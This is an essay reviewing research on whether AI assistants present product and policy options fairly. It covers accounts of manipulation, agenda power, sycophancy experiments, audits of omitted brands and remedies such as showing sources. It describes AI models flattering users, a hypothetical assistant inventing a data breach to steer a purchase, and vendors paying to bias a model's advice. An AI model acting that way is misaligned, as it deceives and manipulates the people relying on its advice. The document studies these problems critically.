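Researchers and critics use at least five standards to judge which texts present options more fairly, often without stating them. Each standard gives a bad answer in some cases.

Alessa and colleagues used fidelity to the source as the standard for summaries of customer reviews. This standard works less well when the source is an advertisement. If an assistant accurately condenses product B's brochure, keeping its enthusiastic tone and omitting price rises as the brochure does, the summary is still an advertisement. Fidelity also can't determine which sources the assistant should have read.

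Equal treatment means giving each option the same space, tone and columns in the table. For the saver discussed earlier, one index-fund provider was better whatever the market did. A text that lists two strengths and two weaknesses for each provider treats them equally but hides this fact, which matters most to the saver. A text can also treat three products equally and leave out the others.

A third standard is whether the person makes the same choice they would have made without AI. Experimenters need this comparison to measure influence, but that doesn't by itself make it a standard of fairness. In the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment, AI advice made people less likely to keep a worse hotel room just because they had already paid for it. By this standard the advice distorted their choice, although most people would call it help. Choices made without AI are usually influenced too,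 by how a shop arranges its shelves or a search engine ranks its results.

It seems better to ask what the reader would choose with full information and enough time to think. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) approximates this for political opinions using four earlier deliberative polls. In these polls, a random sample of Americans gave their views before and after reading balanced briefing material, discussing it in small groups and questioning competing experts. For the study, 4,088 other people chatted with one of six AI models about the same 65 proposals. On average, the chats moved opinions in similar directions to the polls. A control group that chatted about travel showed no such pattern.

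The match was only partial. The polls brought people's opinions closer together, while opinions spread out slightly after the chats, though not clearly more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues also concede that somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing material and can't do so from a "view from nowhere". The neutrality argument therefore applies to the standard as well.

Even if we knew exactly what a reader would choose with full information, we wouldn't know how they came to choose it. Suppose product B is the best one for a firm, and an assistant persuades the manager to buy it by inventing a data breach involving product A. The lie leads the manager to the same choice that full information would have.

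Openness about purpose would rule out a hidden commission, but it does little about promotion that still works when labelled, as in the bookshop experiment. It also doesn't help when an omission is accidental, as when a model never mentions Craftsman drills, because there is no purpose to disclose.

Because the standards give wrong answers in different cases, breaking one is a reason to ask for an explanation but doesn't prove unfairness. An assistant that recommends B over A doesn't treat them equally, but the company can defend this if the recommendation rests on facts that would persuade a well-informed manager. The invented data breach would be hard to defend in a similar way.

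### Three accounts of manipulation

A text can be unfair without being manipulative. If an assistant makes an honest mistake in a price table, the mistake is unfair to a vendor, but few people would call it manipulation. Philosophers disagree about what makes an unfair text manipulative.

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. They compare two groups of friends. The first group parades martinis in front of someone who loves them but shouldn't drink. The drinker knows what the friends are doing and can resist or give in, so this is temptation, not manipulation. The second group secretly agrees to post articles about the calories in alcohol where the drinker will see them, and the drinker stays sober. This is manipulation, even though the drinker agrees that the decision was good, because the friends influenced it without the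 drinker noticing.

Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*, objects that "hidden" is hard to define. A government that prints graphic warnings on cigarette packets doesn't explain the psychology that makes them work, but that hardly makes the warnings manipulative. Susser and colleagues answer that people rely on assumptions that usually hold. Smokers can guess that health officials want to discourage smoking. If it turned out that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the warnings to get smokers to drink instead, their assumption would be wrong, and they would rightly feel manipulated.

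In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, Sunstein (2016) instead defines a statement as manipulative if it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. This definition covers sales talk that rushes the reader past the price. But applying the word "sufficiently" requires a judgement about how much reflection a choice deserves, and people often ask for advice because they want to think less about something. "Buy B" hardly engages the payroll manager's reflection, yet it may be what a busy manager asked for.

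*Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) discusses a version of Noggle's account in which someone manipulates by intentionally leading another person's attitudes away from ideals of good reasoning. Under these ideals, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. The ideal for attention is useful for AI-written text. An adviser who tells a saver only about the one fee on which the worse provider is cheaper says nothing false, but deliberately misdirects the saver's attention.

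This account doesn't easily cover nagging and peer pressure, since they needn't trick anybody. Noggle has since widened it to include any attempt to get someone to make a mistake, including giving in against their own better judgement. An assistant that asked the manager five times whether they were sure about not buying B could then count as manipulative.

The accounts differ on two cases from the experiments. In one, the lists of drills never included Craftsman, apparently without anyone planning it. The other is the labelled promotion in the bookshop. The table includes a fourth account, from the philosopher Michael Klenk, who argues that manipulation is a kind of carelessness.

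| Account | Craftsman missing by accident | Labelled promotion that still works |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Not manipulation, because nobody meant to hide anything | Depends on whether readers understand how the text is steering them |
| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Unclear, as the definition above doesn't mention intention | Depends on how much room the text leaves for thought |
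| Leading away from good reasoning (Noggle) | Not manipulation, because nobody was trying to | Manipulation if the seller wants readers to believe or notice the wrong things |
| Carelessness (Klenk) | Manipulation if the company used the lists to influence people and didn't care whether they gave good reasons | Manipulation if the seller cared only whether people chose the book |

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, describes manipulation as sometimes hidden but always careless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his view as holding that a manipulator disregards whether a method of influence reveals reasons to the person being influenced. This fits AI companies better than an account based on deliberate deception, since a company might train a model on whatever keeps users chatting or buying without wanting to deceive them. The first time its model omits a good product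 may be bad luck, but Klenk's description starts to fit if an audit reveals the omission and the company ignores it because sales are fine.

Labels make an influence less hidden, but a label can disclose the payment without disclosing the method. Someone who has used search engines for years will take "Sponsored" to mean that a seller paid for the position. They have no reason to suspect that the chatbot is deliberately describing every other book flatly, as the models in the bookshop did. A usually reliable assumption then fails in the way Susser and colleagues describe, so even on their account the labelled version may well have been manipulative. It would be harder to call it manipulative if the label also explained the method, even if just as many people chose the book.

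Susser and colleagues add that an attempt to manipulate someone counts as manipulation only if it succeeds, just as a lie deceives only if someone believes it. They use the term "manipulative practices" for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people. Researchers can identify these practices by studying only a model's text, but they also need evidence about the reader to show that someone was manipulated.

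Much of this disagreement may not need settling. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests identifying which feature of an influence provoked the complaint and asking whether that feature is objectionable. The maker of product D can reasonably complain about being left out of every list, whether or not "manipulation" is the right word.

### Power over the agenda

Political scientists have long treated control over the options as a form of power distinct from persuasion. E. E. Schattschneider wrote in *The Semisovereign People* (1960) that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". He meant that the side that decides what a political fight is about has a large advantage in winning it.

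Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in their 1962 article "Two Faces of Power" that a group can have power by keeping an issue from ever being raised. Other researchers at the time measured power by who got their way in actual decisions, such as city council votes. Bachrach and Baratz give the example of a professor who plans to attack an old policy at a faculty meeting but then sits through it in silence. The minutes would show no conflict and no loser. They also allowed that people can unconsciously keep issues from being raised, so a skewed list of options can involve this kind of power even if nobody skewed it on purpose.

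Controlling the order of decisions can be just as powerful. Suppose three partners are choosing their firm's payroll software together and rank the products as follows.

| Partner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | A | B | C |
| Lee | B | C | A |
| Max | C | A | B |

Kim and Max prefer A to B, Kim and Lee prefer B to C, and Lee and Max prefer C to A. Each product loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this possibility in 1785. If the partners vote on two products first and then put the winner against the third, the final choice depends entirely on which two they vote on first.

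| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Product they buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

In all three orders, the product that enters last wins, so the partner who sets the order can pick the product without changing anyone's mind. The order still determines the winner when partners look ahead. With the first order, Kim can foresee that A will lose to C, Kim's last choice, and vote for B at the start. B then wins both votes. If all three partners look ahead in this way, the three orders produce B, C and A. The winner under each order has changed, but each product still wins under one of them.

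Little of this applies to a single reader with a steady ranking. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C will choose A whenever a text lists all three products, whatever their order. To get this reader to choose B without changing the ranking, a text has to leave A out.

The circle can return if the reader's preferences are less steady. Suppose the manager compares products in pairs and takes whichever is better on two out of three attributes. If the products rank A, B, C on price, B, C, A on tax filing and C, A, B on support, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, just as with the three partners. The mathematician Kenneth May reported circles of this kind in 1954, when he asked students to choose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. When preferences form a circle, an assistant that compares the products one pair at a time could influence the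 result through the order of the comparisons alone.

A reader can also scroll up and reconsider an option, whereas under the partners' rules a product that loses a vote is gone. A conversation that narrows the options through questions is closer to the partners' meeting. Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant for a restaurant. The assistant asks whether the user prefers meat or fish, then elegant or informal, and each answer removes restaurants that the user never sees. Banchio notes that this power is limited because the assistant doesn't know the user's preferences in advance and the user can reject its final suggestion. Similarly, a waiter who always starts with the most expensive dish persuades some diners but loses the attention of the others.

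### The case for AI advice

People often choose badly even when no text has misled them. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) argues that AI could correct many ordinary mistakes through "choice engines", tools that recommend one or more options based on what people tell them about themselves and their preferences. Someone might ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours, and get a short list.

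Sunstein's main example is buying a car. People tend to give too much weight to costs they face now, which economists call present bias. He cites a study in which car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as if it were worth only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. A choice engine could show that a car costing $800 more would save $8,000 over ten years, rank three models as good, better and best, and leave the buyer free to ignore the ranking.

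A printed label could give the same figures, but it would be the same for everyone. Sunstein describes evidence that calorie labels affect people without self-control problems more than the people they are mainly meant to help. An engine with information about the user could target its help better. It could also let users decide how much to read, and show the ranking of cars both with and without the cost of their pollution. This is a more realistic aim than neutrality, since users would know what the ranking was based on.

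Sunstein recognises that a choice engine could serve its owner instead of its user. For retirement savings, he imagines engines that enrol people in plans with high fees, or in plans that are worse than another in every way. His evidence that engines serving the user already exist is thin. He asked ChatGPT for a large dog suited to a suburban house, got eight breeds and found the answer excellent. He says that he knows a lot about dogs and that the list matched his tastes, but someone who knew nothing about dogs could not have checked it.

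Better evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and many people fear that it pushes users further in whatever direction they already lean. In March 2026, about 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of thirty, which included sharing $3 with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and dividing savings between a bank account and a fund. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or first chatted for a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

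The researchers compared people who leaned in opposite directions on the same decision. Without a chat, their final choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart on average.

| Condition | Chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | Change in the gap between opposite sides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | −0.22 standard deviations |
| Extra-flattering chatbot | 77% | −0.03 (could be chance) |

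The ordinary chatbot flattered people but still closed about a fifth of the gap between the two sides, with both moving towards each other. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 percent expected the gap to widen. Making the chatbot more flattering cancelled nearly all of the narrowing, but didn't push the two sides further apart than they were without AI.

Conlon and Schwardmann think that people learned something from the chats and discounted the flattery. People who had used the ordinary chatbot made smaller errors on the decisions with a correct answer. People who used AI at least weekly also moved further from their first leaning, which would be expected if experience had taught them to discount praise. This last result is a correlation, and frequent users may differ from other people in many ways.

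A narrower gap isn't always an improvement. There is no correct share of $3 to give a stranger, so if people's gifts become more alike after they talk to the same model, they may have thought harder or simply drifted towards the model's view. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 decisions, though clearly in only about ten. It showed some sign of widening in only one, how much to pay for two bags of coffee. With thirty decisions, one such result could easily be chance, but this decision is also among the closest to ordinary shopping.

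The chatbot had nothing to sell, and the experimenters had already fixed the options. The study is therefore strong evidence about advice on a given set of options, but it provides no evidence about chatbots leaving options out.

Other work on flattery is less reassuring. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility in a personal conflict and repair it. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that an earlier version of this work compared a flattering AI with one instructed to be the opposite, so it doesn't show whether people would have behaved better with no AI. The two results are compatible, because flattery could well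 do more damage in a quarrel, where people badly want to hear that they were right, than in a tax calculation.

### One adviser for millions

Human advisers also flatter, forget products and earn commissions. A critic of AI advice therefore has to explain what changes when one model replaces many human advisers.

The clearest change is that mistakes no longer cancel out. Suppose every adviser has some accidental leaning for or against product B, and that it typically shifts the share of clients who buy B by 10 percentage points in one direction or the other. With a thousand advisers whose leanings are unrelated, most of the shifts cancel. If σ is the typical shift of one adviser, n the number of advisers and r the correlation between their leanings, the typical shift in the whole market is

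σ × √(r + (1 − r) / n)

| Who gives the advice | Correlation between leanings | Typical shift in B's market share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent advisers | 0 | 0.3 points |
| 1,000 advisers with similar training and incentives | 0.25 | 5 points |
| One model | 1 | 10 points |

The numbers are invented, but the middle row matters because human advisers read the same trade press and often earn commissions from the same companies, so their errors never cancelled out as well as in the first row. Moving to one model makes this existing problem worse, possibly much worse.

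Competition between models should help, but only if their leanings differ. Hewitt and colleagues found that six models from six companies changed people's opinions in strikingly similar ways, even though users rated the conversations quite differently. In the tests in Japan, different companies' models sent most left-leaning voter profiles to the same small party, which is another reason not to count on variety.

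Newspapers and television also reach millions from one source, but everyone who buys a newspaper can read the same page, and a rival can quote it and complain. A chatbot's answers are private and differ from one user to the next. Susser and colleagues consider this combination of reach and targeting the special danger of digital tools, because it lets a company adapt its influence to each person's weaknesses on a scale no salesperson could manage.

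Centralisation also has an advantage. Researchers can put the same two thousand questions to a model, and its developer can try to correct it overnight, whereas nobody can do either with every financial adviser in a country.

For the payroll manager reading one answer, none of this makes a model's advice different in kind from a consultant's. A false statement or a hidden commission is wrong for the same reasons in both cases. If there is a difference in kind, it is in how many people control the advice. A vendor that wants to influence a thousand independent consultants has to win over each of them, and some will refuse and may talk about it. To influence a model's advice, the vendor needs an agreement with only one company, which can change the advice for every user with one instruction.

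## What helps people keep their own comparison open

A payroll manager can't control what a company tells its model to write, but can avoid depending on a single answer. Some remedies bring back products the answer left out, and others help the manager check the wording or compare products more fairly. Other people can also do some of the checking. Researchers have tested only a few of these remedies on people making choices.

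| Stage | Remedy | Evidence from people's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Which options appear | Listing your own options first | Indirect |
| | Asking what the answer left out | None |
| | Repeating the request, also with other models | None, only tests of models |
| Wording and facts | Opening the sources | Some, mainly from fact-checking |
| | Marking uncertain figures | One experiment, with a large effect |
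| Comparison | Evidence for and against each option | Two experiments, with mixed results |
| | The same attributes for every option | None that isolates it |
| | Random order | Indirect, from hotel searches |
| Who checks | Choosing a better adviser | One experiment, mostly discouraging |

### Finding what an answer left out

If the manager writes down some products before opening the assistant and the answer leaves out one of them, D, the manager can ask about it. The INSEAD trial gives this some support because AI help did less harm when it began after the students had worked out the problem themselves.

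*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which people made a provisional decision before seeing an AI's advice. Deciding first made people rely less on wrong advice, but radiologists who did so also made less use of advice that was more accurate than their own judgement. Both effects may be weaker for a manager who only lists options first, because a list is less of a commitment than a decision. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a list helps people notice options the AI left out.

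A manager who knows only two products can find more names in a trade directory. Managers can also list their requirements without knowing any products. Including those requirements in the request to the AI can bring up brands that were missing from its answer, as Malthouse and colleagues found with Craftsman drills.

People probably do better to leave a favourite product out of the request, because even the ordinary chatbot Conlon and Schwardmann tested mostly raised arguments for the user's initial leaning.

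The manager can also ask the assistant which products it left out and why. Any new names are useful because the manager can look them up. The reasons are less reliable, because a model that listed A, B and C without considering D will usually still give a reason for leaving D out if asked.

Repeating the request helps when D was missing by chance. Search Engine Land reports a test in which 600 volunteers ran the same 12 prompts through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times. The chance of getting the same list twice was below 1 in 100. But two lists count as different even if only one name differs, so the leading brands can still appear in nearly every list. For 204 of the 250 questions in Żatuchin's February round, at least one brand appeared in 80 percent or more of the answers.

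A manager who has used an assistant without web search would probably learn more from a second one that searches the web than from another that doesn't. In September, the three systems Żatuchin tested agreed on the most frequently named brand for 61 percent of the questions. The two that answered without searching agreed with each other more often than either agreed with the one that searched.

### A small audit

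Suppose D's maker asks one model for three payroll products for a forty-person firm. It sends the same request 100 times, each time in a new conversation, and D appears in 12 answers. The best single estimate of D's inclusion rate is 12 percent, but another hundred answers would probably give a slightly different count. The Wilson interval, a standard statistical method, gives a range for the true rate:

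(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of answers, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With p = 0.12 and n = 100, the range runs from 7.0 to 19.8 percent. If the maker repeated the audit many times, about 95 percent of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true rate.

| Answers that name D | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|
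| 0 of 5 | 0 to 43% |
| 0 of 100 | 0 to 4% |
| 12 of 100 | 7 to 20% |
| 120 of 1,000 | 10 to 14% |

A manager who asks five times without seeing brand D has learned little about how often it appears in the model's answers. If D appears in 12 percent of answers, ten requests will produce it at least once about 72 percent of the time (1 − 0.88¹⁰). Repeating ordinary requests won't help the manager find a brand that never appears in the answers to them.

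The audit shows that this model can name D but usually doesn't, at least for this request at the time of the test. The range accounts only for chance differences between answers, not for other wordings of the request or a later version of the model.

Combining several models' answers in one figure can also mislead. If the 100 answers came from five models, 20 from each, one model could have produced all 12 mentions of D. The rate would then be 60 percent for that model and zero for the other four, and the combined 12 percent wouldn't describe any of them.

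The maker also can't conclude that 12 percent is too low. If a hundred products suited the firm equally well and every answer named three, an even spread would put each product in 3 percent of answers, and D would be appearing four times as often as that. If D were one of the three best products for such firms, 12 percent would be too low.

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test with the same difficulty. When researchers asked models for advice on investments, fields of study, careers and startups, AI appeared in 75 percent of the models' lists, usually in first place. The researchers called this prominence rather than bias because no authoritative list specifies how often AI should appear.

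Finally, no buyers took part in the maker's audit, so it can't show how many sales D loses.

### Checking the wording against its source

The methods for making summaries more balanced had mixed results, and sponsorship labels had at best a weak effect, so readers may have to check a text themselves. They seem willing to when it is easy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a study in which people assessed claims with an AI's help and could open the evidence documents beside its prediction. About two-thirds opened every document, and almost everyone opened at least one for each claim.

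When people used the evidence, they relied less on the AI and were more confident in their decisions. But they chose whether to use it, so those who already doubted the AI may have been more likely to do so. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites an earlier question-answering experiment in which people also relied less on wrong answers when those answers listed sources.

People in the fact-checking task were asked to assess claims, and shoppers may be less thorough. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries on product pages, people ranked customer reviews as clearly more helpful than the AI summary. This was a stated preference, though, and someone who prefers reviews may still read only the summary.

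The manager could ask for both versions, such as how many payroll runs succeeded and how many failed, because opening the source doesn't expose equivalence framing. Asking takes almost no effort, but the experiments on AI summaries didn't test it.

### Catching errors

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues measured how much time AI search saves and what happens when it is wrong. In spring 2023, they asked 90 people to choose vehicles for a delivery business. Each person saw five pairs of SUVs and had to pick from each pair the one with more cargo space relative to its length. One group used an ordinary search engine, and the other used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in text.

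| | Search engine | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct choices, first four pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Correct choices, last pair | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The researchers picked the last pair because the model often gave the Toyota 4Runner's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. The two groups rated their tools about equally reliable, so many people evidently didn't notice the error.

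Asking for one fact at a time may be a good habit. Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 30 sent a single query about the last pair, and 23 of them received a wrong answer and followed it. Most of those 23 had pasted in the whole question. Nobody who received a wrong answer checked it with another query. The 11 people who sent four or more queries all got accurate answers and chose correctly, though this was a small group and people decided for themselves how to ask.

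In a second experiment, 120 people made three such choices with a tool built on GPT-3. For one group, the tool marked a number in red if the model had given it a probability of 50 percent or less. For another group, it also marked the more probable numbers in green. On the pair where the model tended to make mistakes, 26 percent of people chose correctly without colours, 53 percent with red alone and 58 percent with both. Most people who saw colours sent at least one more query, which took some extra time.

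The experiment's design favoured the colour-coding. Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query about the last pair, where they expected it to make errors with low confidence. But a model can also be wrong with high confidence, and a green mark would then make the error look safer. Even with the warnings, more than four in ten people chose the wrong car.

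Both models are far behind current ones, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of today's assistants. But people could well still fail to question a plausible number, and they might check even less if errors are rarer.

### Evaluative AI

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) compares two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, but never picks an answer. Miller thinks decision aids should be more like Prudence and calls this approach evaluative AI.

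An evaluative system may first narrow down the options. The person then chooses which option to examine, and the system presents the evidence for and against it. It can also explain the trade-offs between any two options, whereas a system that defends a recommendation mostly explains why the other options are worse.

Miller sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights three of seven possible diagnoses. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, sees that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it.

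The payroll manager can imitate this by asking for the cases for and against B, then doing the same for D. If the system narrows the options, its list can leave out D, as any other list can, so the manager needs to be able to add products.

Looking for evidence against a favoured option may help most. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option didn't do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions formed an early view and then looked for evidence against it.

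Le and colleagues tested evaluative AI with 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw the same six facts about a house, such as its age and location. One group also saw a statistical model's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three price bands, without a prediction. The software calculated the weight of each piece of evidence as

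weight = log [P(fact | this price band) / P(fact | the other bands)]

Suppose 60 percent of high-priced houses have a fireplace, compared with 20 percent of the others. The ratio is 3, and its logarithm, the weight, is positive, so a fireplace supports "high". A ratio below 1 gives a negative weight, which counts against that price band.

| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for every band, no prediction |
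|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 24% |
| Average time for the task | 17.9 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

People who saw the evidence for every band also scored slightly better on a measure that combines accuracy with confidence. But the researchers chose houses so that the model was wrong half the time, which favours any method that makes people follow it less. If the percentages in the table stayed the same for a better model, hiding the prediction would lead people to accept about 21 fewer of every 100 wrong predictions and reject about 7 more of every 100 right ones. If the model were wrong less than about a quarter of the time, people would make more mistakes without the prediction.

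Evidence can also mislead people. In a smaller follow-up, the evidence for one house favoured "medium" when the right answer was "high", and everyone who saw that evidence chose "medium".

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The AI help was right 70 percent of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation were about as accurate as those who got one, but took 48.5 seconds instead of 28.9.

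The recommendation did affect how much evidence people needed before they said yes. Benk and Miller measured this threshold as

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

c measures, in standard deviations, how strict a threshold people used for reporting a theme, and a higher c means a stricter threshold. It is calculated from how often they correctly found a theme and how often they reported one that wasn't there. Compared with having no AI, a recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence alone lowered it by 0.09, which could be chance. People with more relevant knowledge were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their thresholds were no steadier.

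Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias. It would be serious in forensic analysis, where a false match could implicate an innocent person. But people started out very strict in the word puzzles, so being slightly less strict wasn't necessarily worse. The researchers also compared each group with the group that had no AI, and the gap between 0.19 and 0.09 isn't a strong reason to think that evidence alone works differently from a recommendation.

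Both experiments used questions with right answers. The best payroll product depends partly on what the firm wants, and neither experiment tested whether evaluative AI helps with that kind of choice.

### Fixed attributes and random order

If the manager decides what to compare before seeing any products, an assistant can't choose criteria that favour one of them. This is a sensible precaution, but no experiment here isolates its effect. Everyone in the house-price experiment saw the same six facts, so that experiment can't show what difference a fixed set makes.

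A fixed table can also have the wrong columns. For example, a saver might compare two index funds by their fees instead of by how much money they would receive at the end.

In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tried another way to get people to question the criteria. Their software suggested criteria for a shortlist and showed some participants a critique of at most two sentences with its suggestions. The payroll manager, for example, might read that counting features favours products with many features a small firm won't use. The critiques prompted some of the 24 participants to think more critically, but how people experienced them depended partly on how urgent and important the task was. The study was too small to show whether the shortlists improved.

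Random order stops one product from always benefiting from first place. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) describes an experiment on the travel site Expedia in which some people saw hotels in random order. The economist Raluca Ursu found that a hotel's position affected whether people looked at it, but not whether they booked it once they had looked. Random order should therefore matter little in a list of three that the manager reads to the end. In a long list, it could push the most suitable product down to where nobody looks.

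### Choosing between advisers

People could avoid much of this work if they could recognise a good adviser and switch to it. Schleef tested this with 284 Americans, who repeatedly chose a lottery from a list of ten. The lotteries paid $0, $5 or $10 with different probabilities. Schleef first measured how much risk each person liked, then used two algorithms to select and order the lotteries on the lists. One ranked lotteries by their value to the person, and the other favoured lotteries that the person would like but that cost the platform less.

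After ten rounds with each algorithm, people received $1, which they could spend to raise their chance of getting the algorithm of their choice for the last ten rounds. If they spent nothing, they had an even chance of getting it, and if they spent the whole dollar, they were certain to. They knew the algorithms only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2".

The biased algorithm made people choose lotteries worth about 70 cents less on average. Each list showed only the top ten of 20 lotteries, so some of this loss may have come from which lotteries were left out rather than how the list was ordered. People did adapt, choosing the first lottery on the list 45 percent of the time with the better algorithm and 21 percent of the time with the biased one.

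Yet they were willing to pay only 14 cents on average for the better algorithm. This low figure isn't a mistake in itself, because the algorithm's advantage was too small to justify its price, so someone who cared only about money would have paid nothing. More worryingly, the amount people paid hardly depended on how much they had gained from it. Their gains, the time they saved and the order of the algorithms together explained only about 3 percent of the variation in what they paid.

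Choosing an assistant is harder than the task Schleef's participants faced, because lotteries state their odds and most people don't buy a product such as payroll software twenty times. But the participants had no reviews or audits of the algorithms, and these could make choosing an assistant easier.

An assistant can also check text that somebody else wrote. In *Pocket Expert or Placebo?*, DuBois and Guzman (2026) registered a trial planned for September 2026. About 100 people would choose between second-hand electronics listings, and half of the people would have an AI assistant. The trial would test whether the assistant brings people's responses to warning signs, such as implausible discounts and unsafe payment methods, closer to those of hired scam experts. The registration contains no results.

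### Is the effort worth it?

Many people ask an assistant because they don't want to compare products, so a remedy that restores the comparison removes the benefit they wanted. Spatharioti's participants finished in half the time with AI search and liked it much better. In BIT's experiment, far more people dropped out when they had to use an assistant that asked them to reflect than when they had no AI.

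People may approve of a more demanding adviser but not want to use one. When Miller described Bluster and Prudence to an audience of more than 100, only three people preferred Bluster. But Miller also cites experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice when a method made them think before following an AI, and they liked those methods least.

Miller recommends evaluative AI mainly for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when a person is accountable and has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also reserves the extra effort for such decisions.

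A rough calculation can help with the rest. Suppose an hour of checking gives the payroll manager a one-in-ten chance of finding an equally good product that costs $1 less per employee per month. With forty employees, that product would save $480 a year, so the hour is worth $48 on average in the first year, which may be about what an hour of the manager's time costs. For a $7 e-book, even ten minutes of checking would be hard to justify.

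Not every reader has to do the checking. A consumer organisation could run the same hundred requests once and publish the results for every buyer. An assistant could mark doubtful figures and show sources beside its claims by default, and still give a recommendation to people who want one, such as a manager in a hurry. The company that runs the assistant would bear most of the cost.
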